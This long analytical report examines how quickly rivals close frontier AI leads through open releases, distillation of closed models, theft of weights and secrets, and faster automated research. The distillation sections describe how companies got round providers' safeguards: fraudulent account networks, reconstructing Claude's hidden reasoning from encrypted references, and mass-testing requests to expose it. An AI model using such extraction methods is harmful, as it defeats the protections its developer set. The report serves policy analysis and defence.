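| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT would make the period nearly 20 months.

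The apparent halving of catch-up times, from 17 to 8.5 to 4.8, rests on only three numbers, and each depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues tested two starting models for the agent era, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.2, which did better on their own benchmarks, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era. They treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the era because users found it more reliable. That may well be the right choice, but it means they pick the starting model by user experience and then use benchmarks to judge when another model has matched it.

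The result would change again if the agent era started in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was still behind Opus 4 in CAISI's agent tests, so the first catch-up on those tests took more than five and a half months.

Their first era contains a counterexample too. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as having matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with a composite score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. That was 7.5 months after GPT-4o's release in May, compared with 8.5 months for o1-preview in the supposedly faster era that followed.

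The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On SemiAnalysis's composite, the original R1 fell short of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and only the May 2025 update caught up. On the ECI, the original R1 was ahead of o1-mini, which came out on the same day as o1-preview and scores slightly higher than it. That cuts the second catch-up time from 8.5 months to 4.3. Catch-up times would then fall from 17 months to 4.3 before rising to between 4.8 and six.

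The agent benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on them, but Fable scores higher on the ECI, and Cloutier and colleagues prefer it for their daily work. They doubt that longer safety testing delayed the closed models and so made the followers look faster, because Anthropic probably held back Mythos for about 114 days, roughly half as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4.

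Open developers now catch up faster, but they haven't gained on the leading companies when the gap is measured in releases, because the leaders also release models more often. The average time between the leaders' major releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At those rates, in the time an open model took to match the era's first closed one, the leaders could have made about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, or 3.6 if the third era's gap is measured from GPT-5.2.

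Open developers seem to be quicker than they were in 2023, when more than a year passed before any of them matched GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Since late 2024, their catch-up times have mostly been between four and nine months, with no clear trend. If the halving pattern continued, catching up would take about ten weeks in the next era, but there is little reason to expect that.

### Whether open releases will continue

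All of these figures depend on companies choosing to release their models' weights, and some have stopped doing so for their best models. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' own services. Meta had released the world's strongest open model less than two years before Muse Spark.

Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights widened the gap between the best closed and open models. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4 and the best open one, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, a difference of almost eight points. Muse Spark scored 155.1, so publishing its weights would have cut the difference to about four points without any change in what anybody knew how to build.

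Other companies have instead moved toward fewer restrictions. Moonshot put restrictions on the use of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but none on Kimi K2.5 or K2.6, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro without restrictions in April 2026. Epoch AI still described China's AI industry as heavily open-weight in October 2026.

A company's incentive to release its weights probably weakens as it approaches the frontier. A developer in fifth place loses few sales by giving its model away, and it gains users and attention while making it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Once its model is among the best, it could sell access instead, and releasing the weights would let hosting companies undercut it. Meta fits this pattern, since it closed its model just as it caught up, but Moonshot so far does not.

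Ending open releases would do little to lengthen the leader's advantage over its closest rivals. The leading companies already keep their best weights private, so most open models come from followers, and large developers train their own models. Smaller companies, universities and most governments would be much worse off. They can now run and modify a model that is perhaps half a year behind the frontier, but without new releases they would depend on a handful of companies for anything better than the models already released.

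## How distillation narrows a lead

A follower can learn from a closed model without getting its weights, because the leader sells access to the model's answers and the follower can train on them. This is called distillation. In the original technique, from 2015, a student model learned to match the probabilities its teacher gave to the possible outputs. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so followers have to train on the text alone. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for training on text alone.

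### From a rival's answers to a training set

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompts in an area where the follower is weak, preferably problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Send them to the stronger model and collect its answers, with as much of the working as possible.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong, garbled or repetitive.
4. Train the follower's own model to reproduce the rest, word by word. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

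About ten weeks after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an unusually open account of distillation, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024). They selected olympiad-level mathematics problems with numerical answers and no pictures. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, so the team prompted o1-mini to fill in the gaps in its own summaries. After training on tens of thousands of the resulting solutions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, one more than o1-preview.

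A follower can also use the stronger model as a judge during reinforcement learning. The follower's model writes answers, the stronger model scores them against a list of criteria, and the scores become the reward. This is most useful for work with no answer key, such as an essay or a design. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way.

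### What the Reuters review found

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The records show distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Companies have built software to automate it, and they employ specialists to prepare the training material. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction to distill American models.

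One of Reuters' examples is a separate experiment by Huang and colleagues. They selected about 5,000 of their o1 answers that contained reflection and self-correction, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. All the examples were about mathematics, but the team tested the model on other things.

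| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions from Auto-J | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions from LIMA | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Rejecting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety questions from WildSafety | 92.0 | 86.5 |

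The model learned a way of working but no new facts. It planned better and questioned false premises more often, but its longer answers gave it more chances to make things up, including the results of web searches it had never run. The planning scores come from three people's ratings of answers to only 100 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The WildSafety result fits Anthropic's warning that a model's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it.

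In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested what a small student model gains from distillation. They measured both how often it solves a problem on one try and whether it solves it at all in 256 tries. When they distilled only on problems the student could already solve occasionally, it solved them more reliably but didn't solve more of the hardest ones. A student that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers did solve new problems. Kim and colleagues think this is because R1's answers contained knowledge the student lacked, although DeepSeek's student also saw far more examples.

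Their experiments also show that a follower can get most of the benefit of someone else's reinforcement learning without doing any itself. Reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 62.6% to 74.8%. When they instead trained the original model on the improved model's answers, it scored 74.2%, achieving 95% of the same gain. Training it on its own correct answers raised its score only to 63.4%. Conditions were ideal, since teacher and student began as the same model.

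### Why the follower still needs a good model and its own chips

Small models gain the most from distillation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek got better results from training students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on R1's answers than from trying reinforcement learning on small models directly. A developer that wants a frontier model needs more than distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and Lambert points out that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

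R1-Zero is good evidence for this view, since it came close to the finished R1 without any worked examples of reasoning. But it started from a very strong base model. Huang and colleagues likewise chose the Qwen mathematics model as their student because it was already exceptionally good at mathematics.

Judging is also expensive at this scale. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so grading each one with Claude would have taken as many exchanges. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3 came out, Lambert calls such numbers very small and doubts that Chinese developers could afford the strongest American models as judges. Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers.

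### The companies' own accounts

In a February disclosure, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered seven companies and gave figures for five.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of September figure |
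|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These figures are all minimums. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic had also told two senators in June that accounts linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one the September figure covers, so the two figures can't be added.

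Lambert guessed that each exchange in the February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would total 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Nobody knows how much of this data was usable, and Lambert warns that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse.

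The counts of this traffic include requests that mainly served customers rather than training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers, though the companies also saved some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

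Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since these companies compete with it and it has long supported export controls on chips to China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, labels the earlier figures as allegations by the provider. Still, the September report describes specific methods. It says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

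In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI alleges Chinese startup DeepSeek attempted to clone U.S. AI models*, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees hiding the source of their requests by sending them through third-party services, and employees had also written code to collect the answers automatically.

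### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the strongest official claim, that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't establish how much it helped them.

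Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but all three came out at least five months after the original R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which it announced 37 days after Fable 5's release. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered. Anthropic's report doesn't mention Fable in its account of Moonshot's campaign, and it describes only Z.ai as targeting Fable.

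The timing doesn't support the official view. China's lag behind the United States has ranged from about three to nine months since mid-2025, with no clear trend, while the distillation that Anthropic reports has grown enormously. If distillation were the main force closing the gap, the gap should have shrunk more. But it might have widened without distillation, because American progress sped up over the same period.

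scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the benchmark record, and found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since between August and October 2025. But the analyst offers several other explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading, that the index tests skills developers can easily train for, and that the comparison picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

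ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. This suggests that a Chinese company with ByteDance's money and data can keep up without distilling American models. It is much weaker evidence about Moonshot or Z.ai, which have neither.

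Distillation probably matters most when a follower enters an area where it has little of its own to build on, as Chinese developers did with coding agents. It matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distills, adds that Chinese companies could instead hire human experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do at a cost of billions of dollars, but distilling is cheaper and less trouble.

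### What happens when leaders block it

Even a very successful block on distillation would lengthen the lag only gradually. In the earlier example based on Gan's equation, the follower is six ECI points, or about five months, behind. It gains 14 points a year, eight from its own research and six from copying. If distillation supplies half of the copying and the leader stops it completely, the follower's progress drops immediately to 11 points a year. After a year, the follower would be about 8.4 points, or seven months, behind. That two-month increase would be hard to distinguish from the effects of release timing. The lag would eventually settle at about ten months.

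Leaders have several ways to make distillation harder:

- They look for accounts that send many similar prompts or share payment details, then ban them.
- They show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.
- They demand proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a banned country.
- They can subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommend, although a mistake would give a paying customer worse answers.

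Followers have found ways around many of these defenses. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted references that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Another developer tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

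Blocking distillation can also just send the follower to another company's model. Z.ai tried to distill Fable's cyber skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the best model of another American company, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. A follower can use whichever strong model is least protected, so one company's defenses won't slow it much unless rivals have similar ones.

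The best evidence that blocking distillation slows followers is the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model, which had been planned for November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible for the delay, and that new American limits on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

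This is one anonymous account of one model, and the report came out before November ended. GLM-5.5 also has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, and a jump of that size can cause delays by itself. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models of two to three trillion. If that claim holds up, Z.ai has partly made up for the delay with its own engineering. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups.

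### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. Their result is consistent with this: their student model beat o1-preview, but it had learned from o1-mini, which solved 21 of the 30 problems, compared with the student's 13.

A follower can partly get around this limit by choosing which answers to learn from. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 25% of the time. If the follower collects eight answers to each problem, it has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and it can throw the wrong ones away. Its model then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. A follower can also combine several teachers and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which for a time was better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and credits much of that to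 distillation from internal versions of Opus.

Filtering doesn't help with problems that no teacher solves. In Gan's full model, diffusion stops once the follower is ahead, so the follower can pass the leader only through its own research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from developers with the most compute. A follower that relies on distillation because it is short of chips is therefore poorly placed to take the lead.

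### When the leader withholds its best model

A follower needs access to a model to distill it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it had made generally available. Once a model is on sale, copying can start almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each month that a leader keeps a model private therefore delays distillation from it by about a month. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the company released Fable 5, a public model of similar strength, and rivals couldn't learn from Mythos Preview's answers during that time.

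A leader that withholds a model gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one. Lambert thought no leading company would risk giving up direct sales to developers by offering its best models only inside its own products. He also notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so followers could still learn a good deal from the weaker models that leaders keep selling.

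## How espionage and leaks could erase a lead

A company can stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it off the market, but they could still steal it. A thief could take the model's weights, the methods the company used to build it, or the designs of the company's chips and data centers. What the thief takes determines how much of the lead the theft closes, and for how long.

### What each kind of theft would do to a lead

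| What the thief takes | What it still needs | Likely effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Chips to run the model, and the ability to build the next one | Closes the whole gap at once, but the gap starts to reopen immediately |
| Algorithmic secrets | Compute, data and skilled engineers | Closes part of the gap over months, for weeks or years |
| Chip or data center designs | Factories, parts and time | Closes little at first, but could last longest |

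Stolen weights are most valuable right after the theft. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the thief can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. The thief also avoids the cost of training. An earlier RAND report on protecting weights (2024) notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a frontier model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

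The advantage from stealing a model fades because the leader keeps improving its own. In the earlier example based on Gan's equation, the follower stays six ECI points, or about five months, behind. Suppose it steals the leader's best weights but learns nothing from them about how to build a model. Its own models improve at the same rate as before and reach the stolen model's level about five months later, when the leader has regained its full lead. If the follower instead learns every method used to build the stolen model and builds on it, the gap reopens more slowly, to 2.4 points after six months and 3.8 after a year. Real cases would probably fall in between, since weights reveal some of these methods.

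Like anyone running an open-weight model, the thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, and it can't use those chips for research at the same time.

Stolen algorithmic secrets can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though they don't include a working model. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who stole that technique before it was published could have made their later models much more useful. Such secrets can also be very small. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

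A secret stays valuable until others find it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that can take anywhere from weeks to years. OpenAI's recipe for reasoning models was apparently near the short end of that range. Stealing it on the day OpenAI announced o1-preview would have saved DeepSeek at most the 130 days it then took to release R1, though an earlier theft could have saved more.

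Stolen chip designs take the longest to become useful, because the thief has to find a factory that can make the chips. But if the thief succeeded, the effect could outlast many generations of models, since compute is the clearest American advantage over China. The software that coordinates thousands of chips is useful sooner, because a thief may be able to adapt it to chips it already owns.

### What the Ding case established

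The best-documented AI case involves data center technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered Google's own AI chips, how its chips communicate and the software that combines them into supercomputers. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

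In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

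Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison and about $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government accuses them of taking part in the theft or supporting it. The government didn't have to prove this at trial to impose sanctions.

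The theft convictions don't establish that anybody built a copy of Google's system, so the case is poor evidence that espionage has narrowed a lead. It is better evidence of how long a theft can go on. Ding was not a professional spy, yet the authorities didn't arrest him until March 2024, 22 months after he started copying files. That is about three times China's average lag behind the United States.

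Model weights have also got out, but through leaks. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither company led the field, so the leaks gave outsiders a good model without erasing anyone's lead.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, which the security startup Hacktron carried out as a demonstration. Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts, reached internal code, and made a harmless change request to prove it had access. This shows that OpenAI had a serious weakness, but not that a government used it.

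No state has been proven to have stolen frontier weights, but this is only weakly reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. A country that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet, because the developer might otherwise find out how it happened.

### How secure the leading companies are

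RAND's 2024 report gave the industry a common scale for protecting weights. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
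| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In a race between countries, the step from level 3 to level 4 matters most. RAND estimates that the leading state groups can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a company at level 3 is exposed to a fairly routine operation. Security gets much more expensive above level 3. RAND's example system has two independent layers of protection at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

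Outside estimates of companies' security levels have hardly changed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts the general view at levels 2 to 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

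These ratings are rough, and the latest comes from anonymous sources. Some of the experts behind the scale thought RAND's level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Still, none of the three estimates puts a typical leading company at the level RAND considers necessary to defend against ordinary state operations.

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could already build level 5 facilities for running finished models. These would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. Such facilities might suit a national security agency, but it would be hard to use them to serve a billion customers or to do research on a model that changes every week.

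A company's secret methods are harder to protect than its model weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a second set of five levels for secrets, and note that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. A rival could then learn how to build the company's next model even if the current one stayed safe.

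### What Soviet spies gained from the Manhattan Project

Soviet spies got inside the American atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union still finished its own bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses this case to argue that a leader can stay years ahead even if it doesn't keep all its secrets.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. But the Soviet Union didn't start its first plutonium production reactor until mid-1948, so for about three years it had a working design but no plutonium to build it with.

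The theft almost certainly shortened the lag, since Soviet scientists knew which design would work and could skip much of the search for one. It is hard to say by how much, because the 49 months in Bostrom's table already include the effect of spying, and nobody can observe how long the Soviet Union would have taken without it. If the spies saved one year, the lag would otherwise have been 61 months, and theft removed a fifth of it. A saving of two years would mean theft removed a third, and even four years would mean only about half.

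Britain's experience suggests why so much of the lag remained. British scientists had worked openly on the Manhattan Project, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Once a country knew roughly how to build a bomb, its speed seems to have depended more on the resources it committed than on further information.

For AI, the bomb design corresponds to an algorithmic secret and the plutonium to compute. The comparison therefore supports the view that stolen methods won't make up for a severe shortage of chips. It is a poor guide to stolen weights, because a finished model, unlike a finished bomb, can be copied onto as many chips as the thief owns.

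AI leads are also much shorter than the nuclear lead of the 1940s. A theft that saved a rival one year would have left most of that lead in place, but it could erase an AI lead completely, because almost every AI lead since 2023 has lasted less than a year.

### Whether theft puts a ceiling on leads

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the risk of model theft to argue against winner-takes-all thinking. A decisive strategic advantage probably requires a very large lead. But AI companies' current security can't stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, and companies are unlikely to fix that soon. A rival that falls behind can therefore catch up by stealing the leader's model, if it has the skill to run and improve that model.

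In the example based on Gan's equation, frequent theft keeps the leader from ever getting far ahead, though it never puts the follower ahead. Suppose the follower steals the leader's best weights every six months. The average lead falls from six points to 3.4 if the follower learns nothing from the weights, and to 1.3 if it learns everything.

This ceiling might not hold if AI progress became much faster. Kokotajlo argues that progress ten or 100 times as fast wouldn't make leaks and successful spying ten or 100 times as common, because people and institutions would still work at their usual speed. If someone steals the leader's weights every six months and progress speeds up tenfold, the leader can gain five years' worth of progress at the old pace between thefts, so theft would limit the lead in months but not in capability.

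He wasn't very confident about this, and AI may also change the rate of theft. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses and defenders can use it to fix them, and nobody knows which side will gain more. A successful theft would also wipe out a large lead as completely as a small one, at least initially. Harjas fears that a rival could steal an AI system that can do AI research by itself, just when the United States most needed its lead. That would be a severe loss, although a thief with fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers.

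A leader can also tighten security as the stakes rise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might help companies secure themselves well enough to stop state attackers. But strong security slows research. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that protecting secrets at the highest levels means limiting remote work, travel and communication. These limits affect far more of a researcher's day than securing the weights does.

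Even a modest slowdown can greatly reduce a lead. If tighter security cuts the leader's progress by 20%, from 14 points a year to 11.2, its steady lead in the example falls from six points to 3.2. That is still much better than having the weights stolen every six months by a thief who learns everything from them, but slightly worse than if the thief learns nothing. If the security also kept secrets from leaking, and so halved the rate at which the follower copies the leader's methods, the steady lead would rise to 6.4 points, more than before the slowdown.

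Deciding when to start upgrading security is harder than deciding what level to aim for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the highest security levels to start planning now, because constructing secure buildings, vetting staff and checking suppliers can take years. A company that waits until AI is visibly speeding up its research may have only months left to do that work, and it can't take back anything a rival has already copied.

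## Whether automated AI research would turn months into a large lead

People did most of the research behind the leads recorded so far. If AI systems take over that work, progress could become much faster, and a rival six months behind might lack improvements that would once have taken several years. This is the strongest objection to relying on the record of short leads, because it could hold even if every number in that record is correct.

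### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarding

Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019, against a view that its supporters often credited to Christiano. On that view, sudden technological jumps are rare and no single project will out-innovate the rest of the world combined. AI will spread through trade and theft, as industrial technology did, and the others will form coalitions against anyone who gets ahead. Christiano expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that forecast and argued that it still left at least a 30% chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned as follows:

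1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of those 30 years is a lead of between three years and about four months.
3. A project can build a lead that long by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's.
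4. It can keep them secret for long enough, because neither spying nor the pressure to make money will speed up as much as research does.

The third step is that a leader can pull further ahead even if the rest of the world combined finds more ideas, because its rivals don't share their private ideas with one another. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. The leader has another 100 that it keeps to itself, its closest rival has 60, and eight smaller projects have 50 each. The others hold 460 private ideas between them, but none of them can use more than 1,060 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more ideas also find new ones faster, the leader's advantage grows.

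Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, living on money from investors or governments and publishing little. He pointed out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. His expectation looks weaker now that leading companies sell access to most of their best models. He also considered why no country had become dominant during the Industrial Revolution by hoarding its technology. England tried to keep its technology from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out, and he thought far more technology leaks from a whole economy than from one company.

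In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut that to six months. He compared that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

### Why faster progress doesn't lengthen a lead in time

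In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later rejected the argument for a more basic reason: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone discovers things ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. At 10 meters a second they are 30 meters apart, and at 30 meters a second they are 90 meters apart, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides nearly all the acceleration, the distance between them stays close to 30 meters, so at 30 meters a second the second car is only about one second behind. The wind stands for progress that both projects can use, such as published research. If most of the leader's progress comes from such sources,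 its lead in time shrinks as both projects speed up.

A small extension of the equation based on Gan's work, which left out this feedback, shows what happens to both kinds of lead. Let A be the leader's capability, B the follower's and G the gap between them. A developer with capability x improves at a rate f(x), because its own AI helps with its research. The follower also copies, gaining d times the gap each year:

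leader's speed = f(A)

follower's speed = f(B) + dG

The gap therefore changes at f(A) − f(B) − dG. If the gap is small, f(A) − f(B) is about f′G, where f′ is the extra speed that each extra point of capability brings. So the gap grows at a rate of

f′ − d.

The lead in time is roughly the gap divided by the leader's speed, G/f(A). That speed itself grows at the rate f′, since each year the leader gains f points and each point adds f′ to its speed. A ratio grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, so the lead in time grows at

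(f′ − d) − f′ = −d.

Faster research has no effect on the lead in months. If nothing diffuses, the follower stays exactly as many months behind as it was, and any diffusion shortens the lead. The gap in capability still widens whenever the pace of research doubles in less time than copying alone would take to halve the gap.

Suppose the pace rises tenfold over a year, which makes f′ about 2.3. A small lead would then change like this:

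| Diffusion rate (d) | Lead in months after a year | Gap in capability after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times as large |
| 0.5 | 61% of what it was | 6.1 times as large |
| 1 | 37% of what it was | 3.7 times as large |
| 2.3 | 10% of what it was | Unchanged |
| 4 | 2% of what it was | 18% of what it was |

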